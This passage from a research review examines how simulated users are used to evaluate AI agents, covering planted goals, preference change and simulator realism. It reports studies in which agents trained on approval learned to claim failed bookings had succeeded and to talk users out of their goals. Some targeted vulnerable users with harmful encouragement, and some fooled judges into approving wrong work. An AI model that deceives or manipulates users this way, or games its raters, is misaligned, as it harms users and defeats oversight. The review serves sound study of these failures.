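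Some of these objectives are hard to apply to people because nobody knows how a person would have changed without the system. For a simulated user, this is easy to work out. In the simulators of Saracay and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, the user discovers nothing unless the agent asks, shows or explains something, so without the agent the goal state stays where it started. The natural shifts reward therefore amounts to scoring against the initial goal. The constrained reward rules out any message that helps the user form a preference, which is what these simulators are meant to measure. An experimenter who wants agents to help users discover their goals has to allow some influence.

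The full planted goal corresponds to the privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues accept that this objective works well if somebody picks a good $\theta^*$, but they worry that nobody can confidently pick one for real people. A simulator's designer picks $\theta^*$ by writing it down. Derek's problem doesn't arise in these two simulators either, because the user's goal can only grow towards the target.

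A fixed hidden target greatly limits how far an agent can steer the user, but the agent can still do so by not mentioning features on which the product it favours does badly. Unlike scoring against the final goal, scoring against the full planted goal penalises such omissions, which is a good reason to prefer the planted goal when one exists.

The drawback, as with Kim and colleagues' trees, is that a good idea outside the list gets no credit. This rules out goals that people build together with no target in mind. For example, a designer and a client might arrive at a garden by responding to each other's sketches, when the client would have been just as happy with several quite different gardens.

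### Agents that learn to work on their users

Experiments with simulated users show that agents exploit these weaknesses once training rewards it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the approval of simulated users. In each round of training, the users gave something like a thumbs up or down, and the model learned from the most extreme reactions.

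In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the agent admitted the error. The agent learned to say the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The last tactic shows the problem with scoring against a final goal that the agent can influence. If the user decides to stay at home, their final goal includes no flight, so an agent that has booked none matches it perfectly, even though it failed to meet the initial goal. The lie is easier to catch, because checking the booking system would expose it whatever the user now wants.

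In a therapy setting, the model also learned to recognise users who would reward harmful encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users, and behaved well with everybody else. Average scores could easily hide this difference in treatment. Filtering the training conversations with a model judge helped in some settings, but in others the agent learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original.

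Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to be exploitable and gave the model background information that hinted at which ones were gullible. They call one of their settings unrealistic. These results show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it does so with real customers. Training on approval would still give a stronger model the same incentive.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) later used a reward close to the real-time reward to train an assistant. The assistant learns to maximise its average rating over the turns of a conversation, with ratings from either the simulated user or an outside judge. The paper then evaluates the assistant on a separate set of 1,024 tasks, each with its own checklist of 10 to 12 requirements, so the score doesn't depend on the ratings used in training.

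An agent can change a simulated user's final choice without special training. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) had GPT-5 play both the assistant and the user in conversations of up to five exchanges. The assistant came under pressure to promote a service provider's goal, while the user had real costs or constraints that weighed against it. The share of users who explicitly approved everything the provider wanted rose from 8% to 24%, and the share who committed at least partially rose from 28% to 48%. All four figures are multiples of four, which suggests there were few tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a benchmark that counted the user's final approval as success would have scored the rise as an improvement.

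Simulated users may be easier to win over than people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that its simulated users were more sycophantic than its human ones. It also found that fine-tuning on people's preferences made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and that people's later preference judgements rewarded both. Replacing simulated users with real ones would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

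Real users often follow an assistant's lead. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) classified the turns of real conversations and found that the system tried to steer the user in about 43% of them and succeeded in 18.3%. Much of this may be harmless, as when a user accepts an offer to continue, and a user can follow a suggestion without coming to want something new.

A planted goal doesn't stop every kind of exploitation. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates agent training tasks with checkable outcomes, compared training with a predictable simulated user to training with more varied ones. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards faster while its real skill at the tasks declined. It probably learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from that simulator, which made a sound check easier to pass. Varying the simulated user's behaviour helps prevent this, and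 testing the agent with a different simulator would help reveal it.

### What oversight loses without a target

An experiment on scalable oversight has to find out how often a judge approves work that is wrong. This requires two separate measurements of each result: whether the judge approved it, and whether it was correct. The quantity of interest is

$$P(\text{judge approves} \mid \text{work is wrong})$$

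Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks with planted goals and gets 55 of them right. The judge approves 70 results, made up of 50 correct ones and 20 (44%) of the 45 wrong ones. The experimenters then train the agent on the judge's ratings. The agent still gets 55 tasks right, but the judge now approves 90 results, made up of 53 correct ones and 37 (82%) of the 45 wrong ones.

The experimenters can tell that this is a failure of oversight because they planted the goals. Without the planted goals, they would see only that approval had risen from 70% to 90%, and might report that the agent had improved. If they defined a correct result as one the judge approves, the judge's error rate would be zero, however badly the agent had misled it.

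A second judge can't replace the missing measurement, because it only shows how often two judges agree, and they may share a weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied replies with "disempowerment potential", roughly those that could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions, and found that raw user feedback favoured them. The researchers then had a preference model, the kind of automatic judge that developers use in training, choose among many replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sometimes picked a disempowering reply when a harmless one was available, though its bias was weaker than the users'. The prompts were artificial, so the rate in ordinary use could be different. But a judge trained on what people like can miss the same problems they miss, and its agreement with a satisfied user is then weak evidence that the work is good.

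Some requirements can be checked without a target, such as whether a booking exists, whether a program passes its tests, or whether a design is within the client's budget. An experimenter could specify only these firm requirements in advance, check them automatically, and leave matters of taste open. The experimenter could then measure the judge's error rate on the firm requirements. On matters of taste, nobody could tell whether the judge had approved a garden because it was good or because it was described persuasively.

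### The case that there is nothing to recover

One objection to scoring against a planted goal is that if people construct a preference during a conversation, there was no earlier true version for the agent to recover. Kanwal and Tran argue along these lines, building partly on Slovic's work. But they also point out that satisfaction alone can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by changing what they want. The objection therefore undermines the planted goal as a standard without making the user's final approval any more trustworthy.

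One way to test the reply is to see whether a constructed preference lasts. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate job features such as salary, commute length and office type on a scale from −5 to 5. The students then chose between two similarly attractive job offers and rated the features again. A week later, after learning that both jobs had fallen through, they rated the features a third time.

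At the start, the students' ratings favoured the job they would later choose by an average of 0.41 points. The gap rose to 0.95 at the moment of decision and fell to 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes. For choices like these, people do seem to return to an earlier state.

This complicates scoring an agent against the user's goal or choice at the end of the conversation, because the user's preferences fit the chosen result unusually well at that point. Agent 1's user might love gravel that day and want the lawn back a week later. Asking the user again after a delay would be a simple check.

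But the result is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Simon and colleagues also asked students how much weight each feature deserved, from 0 to 8. The weight of features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 at the decision and was still 4.75 a week later, so these priorities had not gone back. The features were also familiar. Most students already have some feeling about a long commute, whereas a novice hiker has no earlier opinion about boot tread to return to. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which choosing changes preferences mostly when the initial ones are weak, which is the situation these simulators try to imitate.

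Researchers on consumer choice have had a similar argument. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that people often construct preferences, but argues that much of the evidence comes from their difficulty in judging features in isolation. He thinks people also have more stable, inherent preferences. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree, and prefer to speak of dispositions. A child who has never eaten chocolate has no preference for it, but may already have a liking for sweet things that will decide the matter at the first bite. They describe a model from 1993 in which the value of an option $x$, seen among a set of options $S$, has two parts:

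$$V(x, S) = v(x) + \lambda\, g(x, S)$$

The first part, $v$, is stable. The second, $g$, comes from the context and has weight $\lambda$ (written $\theta$ in their paper). A planted goal is an attempt to write down $v$, while a persuasive agent acts on $g$. The reply is right to the extent that $v$ is the same for all the options and only the context separates them. How far this holds probably varies by requirement. The wheelchair path is the clearest candidate for $v$, but the choice between a lawn and gravel may not belong there.

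Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently hard to test whether a particular choice came from a disposition or from the situation. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a response to Simonson, argues that a person might construct the same preference each time, so a stable preference could still be a constructed one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer research in which people who reflect on trade-offs give more stable answers. If so, some ways of forming a preference are more reliable than others, even when there is no original preference to recover.

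A stronger test would take many people who start out wanting a lawn, show half of them the gravel draft first and the other half an equally good draft with a wildflower meadow, and later show everyone both. If the two groups end up with similar preferences, people had dispositions that a planted goal could reasonably represent. But there was no single goal to plant if each group mostly prefers the draft it saw first, and still does a month later. The test needs real people because a simulated user only follows its update rule.

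If the second result is common, a benchmark could define several acceptable gardens instead of one and count a design as correct if it matches any of them. The user and the agent would have some freedom to shape the goal together, and the experimenter could still catch a judge approving a design that matches none of them. But someone would have to define the acceptable gardens in advance, and a better agent is more likely to design a good garden that nobody thought to include.

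## How people's goals change and how well simulators match them

Two large datasets from 2026, one of everyday conversations and one of programming sessions, suggest that people working with an agent add to their requests very often and reverse them much less often. The exact rates are less certain than they look, because they depend on what counts as a change and some changes don't show up in a transcript.

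### Adding to a request and taking it back

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online to do two tasks of their own choosing with a chatbot, each within ten minutes. As they chatted, participants privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. This produced 2,155 conversations with about four user messages in each, which the researchers sorted into five kinds.

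| Kind of message | Share of users' messages |
|---|---|
| First request | 25.2% |
| Extends, deepens or builds on the task | 57.0% |
| Completely new request | 12.5% |
| Tries again or revises | 2.9% |
| New variation on the task | 2.3% |

The 2.9% is roughly 250 messages, so fewer than one conversation in eight contained such a message. That count still overstates strict revisions because it includes people who repeated a request after a poor answer. The large group of extensions is also hard to interpret because it combines disclosure of existing goals with formation of new ones.

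*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted messages differently and got very different results. In conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, it classed 26.5% of messages as retries of an earlier request that included feedback on what was wrong, and 40.4% as new requests. It has no category for building on a task, so many messages that Jin and colleagues would call extensions must fall into one of these two groups. Neither 2.9% nor 26.5% is a safe estimate of how often people revise their goals.

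*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) counts a narrower event, a follow-up message that adds a kind of requirement the user hadn't mentioned before. Replacing Friday with Saturday wouldn't count, because the user has already mentioned a day. These additions appeared in 19.4% of follow-ups in its commercial conversations and 21.2% in PRISM, a research dataset. The true rates are probably higher, because the detection rules are conservative. In conversations with at least one addition, the first came in the user's second message nearly 60% of the time, and by the third message in 77% of the commercial conversations and 85% of those in PRISM.

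Tests of changing goals contain far more change than *ThoughtTrace* does. In the main conversations of Tack and colleagues, two of the user's seven messages are revisions, about ten times the share in *ThoughtTrace*. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it means the losses they measured are not an estimate of what an ordinary user would experience.

### Reactions people keep to themselves

The private notes in *ThoughtTrace* show how much a transcript leaves out. In one conversation, an inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip to a conference and got a standard checklist. The traveller wrote privately that the checklist felt generic and ignored the conference, but in the next message asked only for a structured breakdown.

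An automatic judge rated how well people's messages covered their reaction to the previous reply, and the average was 2.0 on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes but only 450 in the messages. People mostly kept extending the task, whatever they thought of the reply.

Simulated users tend to be more direct than real people. In Kim and colleagues' simulator, the user always objects when a draft fails a requirement they have discovered, so the agent gets corrections a real person might never send. The contrast shouldn't be overstated, because 72% of the recorded reactions were approval, and asking people to write down a reaction may have given them opinions they wouldn't otherwise have formed, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

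### Programmers who change direction

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions with coding agents from over 700 public code repositories whose developers had agreed to share their logs. GPT-5.4 read a timeline of each session and assigned the user to one of four types. One type, the "mind changer", changes the overall goal partway through. One such user asked the agent to hide a command and later wanted to remove it entirely.

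In the September 2026 data, users were mind changers in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and in 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent carries it out.

These rates are rough. The label describes the dominant pattern in a session, so a precise user who reverses one decision still counts as a nitpicker. GPT-5.4 matched the agreed human label in only 69% of 100 test sessions, and two human annotators working separately agreed with each other in 79%. The true share of mind changers could therefore be well above or below the published share.

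In the same dataset, users pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7% of turns. That figure is much larger but even less useful for this purpose, because it counts both corrections of the agent's mistakes ("you changed the wrong file") and changes of mind ("on second thought, skip the tests").

Finished plans may prompt people to redirect an agent. In 14.7% of interruptions, the agent's last action was finishing a plan, although finishing a plan makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Seeing the plan may have shown people what they didn't want, or it may have given them a convenient moment to raise an objection they already had.

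The dataset misses some changes of mind altogether, because it leaves out sessions in which the developer abandons the agent's work without committing any of it. Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, interviewed or observed eight heavy chatbot users and found other reasons a conversation may not show a change of mind. Seven edited outputs by hand instead of asking for a revision. Seven also had trouble exploring an alternative without losing their context or cluttering the conversation, and some opened a second chat for it. One was afraid to ask for changes in case they ruined what already worked.

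Eight people are too few to show how common these habits are. But if someone changes their mind and starts a second chat, the logs look like those of two users whose goals never changed.

### Standards that shift while people judge

People also change what they want when their only job is to judge results. Shankar and colleagues described an early case in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), in which participants graded a language model's outputs to help build automatic checks. Five participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing criteria as they graded more. A participant whose task involved tweets noticed that some outputs kept hashtags such as "#justdoit" while others just named the brand, a choice that is easy to overlook before seeing both versions.

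Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Discovering a requirement by seeing something that violates it is close to formation, but reinterpreting a criterion is more like revision. Criteria drift also means that human graders may judge the first output and the fiftieth by different standards.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and that some of their earlier concerns faded as new ones appeared. The paper discusses whether this is genuine drift or a response to the particular outputs people saw. If it's a response to those outputs, people's standards depend partly on which drafts they see, as in the garden example.

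A change in someone's rating could reflect a change in the work or in the person. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) separates the two by having people rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves and including the same control idea in both. If a participant rates the control idea a point lower the second time, the researchers add a point to that person's other second-wave ratings. One control idea is a noisy measure, since people seldom give the same rating twice. But studies of simulated users could use this method by showing real users the same draft at the beginning and end of a conversation.

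### A simulator trained on difficult users

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, used the *ThoughtTrace* conversations to train a simulated user that behaves less helpfully than an ordinary language model. They first had GPT-5.6 search all 2,155 conversations for uncooperative behaviour, then merge what it found into 13 types. Six of these concern the goal:

- judging the answer by a criterion the user never stated
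- adding or tightening requirements after the agent has made progress
- adding restrictions that rule out the agent's solution
- switching to another aim before settling the first
- contradicting an earlier statement
- abandoning a request before the agent has resolved it

The other seven are refusing to clarify, insisting on something impossible, leaving out information and then blaming the agent, making false claims, complaining without saying what is wrong, overloading a request, and being rude or entitled.

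Hidden criteria were the most common, with 285 cases, followed by shifting goalposts with 94, so they appeared in at most 13% and 4% of conversations respectively. The published percentages imply a total of about 700 cases, but the text gives 862, so one of the counts is incomplete or wrong. The figures also depend on which behaviours GPT-5.6 was used to detect. People often add requirements after the agent has made progress as part of ordinary collaboration, and Jin and colleagues classed nearly 4,900 messages in the same conversations as extending the task.

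Two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, were trained in three stages. They first learned to predict the next human message in 21.2 million examples. They then learned from *ThoughtTrace* to write a thought, hidden from the agent, before each message. Finally, they were trained by reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. In one task, the simulator plays a customer talking to a support agent. It is assigned one of the 13 behaviours in two-thirds of the examples and none in the rest.

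A model judge scores each of these conversations on whether the behaviour occurs ($e$), whether it comes at a suitable point ($p$), how natural it seems ($n$), and whether the user sticks to the facts of the scenario ($c$). The reward is

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

and it halves if the simulated user describes the behaviour instead of showing it. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a customer who shifts the goalposts convincingly while ignoring the facts of the case can still earn 0.9. That would be a serious flaw in a benchmark with an answer key, because the key depends on those facts.

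In the October 2026 results, the larger model scored higher than every other simulator tested on several measures of realism. Its widest lead was on RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with human ones. It scored 94.0 to Claude Opus 5's 80.6, and most of the difference came from how the simulated user released information and paced the conversation. On a broader index of simulation skills, it led by only 65.7 to 64.9.

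Phan and colleagues then trained agents against the simulator and tested them on eight kinds of task with nine other simulated users. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.1, and those trained with the new simulator averaged 29.5. The average rose to 31.1 when a second model turned the simulated user's private thoughts into advice during training. The agents improved with all nine users, so they hadn't just learned the habits of the one they trained with. No people took part in this test, but including them would be feasible, since Phan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of training simulators that used 283 human participants.

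### Three tests of realism

A simulated user can resemble people in its wording, in how its goals change, or in which agents do well with it. Each kind of resemblance needs its own evidence, because a simulator that matches people in one way may not match them in the others.

Ordinary language models imitate people's wording poorly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 *τ-bench* tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A person might open by asking for help with a return under "Sarah", while a simulator often gave a full name, email address and order number. This makes the agent's job easier. The agent, GPT-5.2, had a success rate of 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

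Prompting a simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, some features of its behaviour became more human-like, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Phan and colleagues report a larger gap on the same benchmark, with a GPT-5.5 agent succeeding 63.6% of the time with people and 82 to 84% of the time when leading models play the user. But Zhou and colleagues measured exactly 63.6% with the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, part of their gap comes from the stronger agent, and a simulator that lowered the GPT-5.5 agent's success rate to 63.6% would be harder to serve than real people.

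A simulated user can also look human but rank systems incorrectly. In tests of simulated searchers, *SimEval-IR* (2026) found almost no overall correlation (0.09) between a classifier-based realism score and how well a simulator ranked search engines. How closely a simulator matched how far down the results people click predicted ranking accuracy better. The reference ranking came from relevance labels, not live users.

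Ideally, simulated users would add, revise and abandon requirements about as often as people do, and for similar reasons. No design described here has met that standard. The behaviours in *MIMESIS* come from real conversations, but the simulator produced them in training far more often than people did. Even if all 862 cases had come from different conversations, only 40% of *ThoughtTrace* conversations would contain one. The timing score may teach the simulator to change its requirements at a plausible moment, but the simulator is assigned to do so in advance, regardless of the agent's work.

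For the other designs, Kim and colleagues' count of 4 reversals in 75 conversations and the sweater study each cover only part of the standard. Neither tests whether a simulated user's goal develops at the right pace.

Anyone choosing between agents most needs to know whether simulated users rank them as real users do, and there is little evidence on this. Zhou and colleagues and *Lost in Simulation* each used one main agent, so neither study could compare rankings. Dai and colleagues tested three agents with both simulated and real users, but their evolving simulator scored two of the agents almost equally, while real users clearly favoured one of the two.

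The most direct comparison comes from *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle people's emotions. Its two simulators produced rankings that correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70, where 1 would mean the same order. Some models still differed by several places between rankings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 both placed lower in the human one. Each simulator's ranking also favoured the model it was built on. With those models removed, the simulators' rankings correlated with each other at 0.93, noticeably more than either did with the human ranking. Agreement among simulators, including the nine in the *MIMESIS* experiment, is therefore weak evidence about human users.

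*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* proposes a way to run this test on ordinary sessions. A model labels the user's reactions, and each session gets a satisfaction total of

$$s = N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}$$

which, after adjusting for the number of reactions, gives a ranking of agents to compare with one from real users. Redirecting the agent counts as zero, so a user who changes their mind doesn't lower the agent's score. But stopping counts as much as accepting, even though a frustrated user may also stop. The same model labels both real and simulated users too, and any mistakes it makes with both could make the rankings look more alike than they are.

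The table summarises the evidence, with a dash where there is little or none.

| Simulated user | Human-looking messages | Human-like goal changes | Rankings that hold with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models on *τ-bench* | No, too polite and forthcoming | Goal is fixed | Untested |
| Tack and colleagues | – | No, revisions are far too frequent | – |
| Kim and colleagues | – | Partly, for short writing tasks | Unclear, small study |
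| Saracay and colleagues | – | Partly, shoppers do need help | – |
| Dai and colleagues | – | Untested with vague goals | Unclear, three agents |
| Phan and colleagues | Best of those compared | Real behaviours, unrealistic rates | Untested |
| *EIBench* | – | – | Mostly |

### Goals that somebody else chose

In most of the human comparisons, participants act out assigned goals, a weakness that better simulators can't fix. Someone playing a customer who wants to return a water bottle doesn't actually have one. They have the instruction in front of them and are paid to follow it, so they have little reason to decide halfway through that they would rather keep the bottle.

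In *Lost in Simulation*, people from four countries were given instructions for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. If they changed their minds during a task, the experiment would record a mistake. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. Most of the people at fault probably misread or forgot part of the instructions. In a real shop, though, a customer who returns one item instead of two may have changed their mind.

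Average success rates can hide such differences. The researchers chose tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated users would average 50%, and with people in the United States it averaged 45%. But the agent succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time. Grouping tasks by the results of just five runs makes some movement towards the middle likely, so these gaps somewhat overstate the simulator's error.

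Studies that use people's own goals instead of assigning them can still miss how goals change. Dai and colleagues' real shoppers were describing past purchases, so their goals could no longer change. Participants in *ThoughtTrace* chose their own tasks, but they had ten minutes for each and didn't have to live with the result. Somebody planning a garden can change their mind after measuring the lawn, getting a quote for the gravel or talking to the person who uses the wheelchair. To observe such changes, researchers would have to follow people for days or weeks through projects they care about, including the decisions they make away from the agent.
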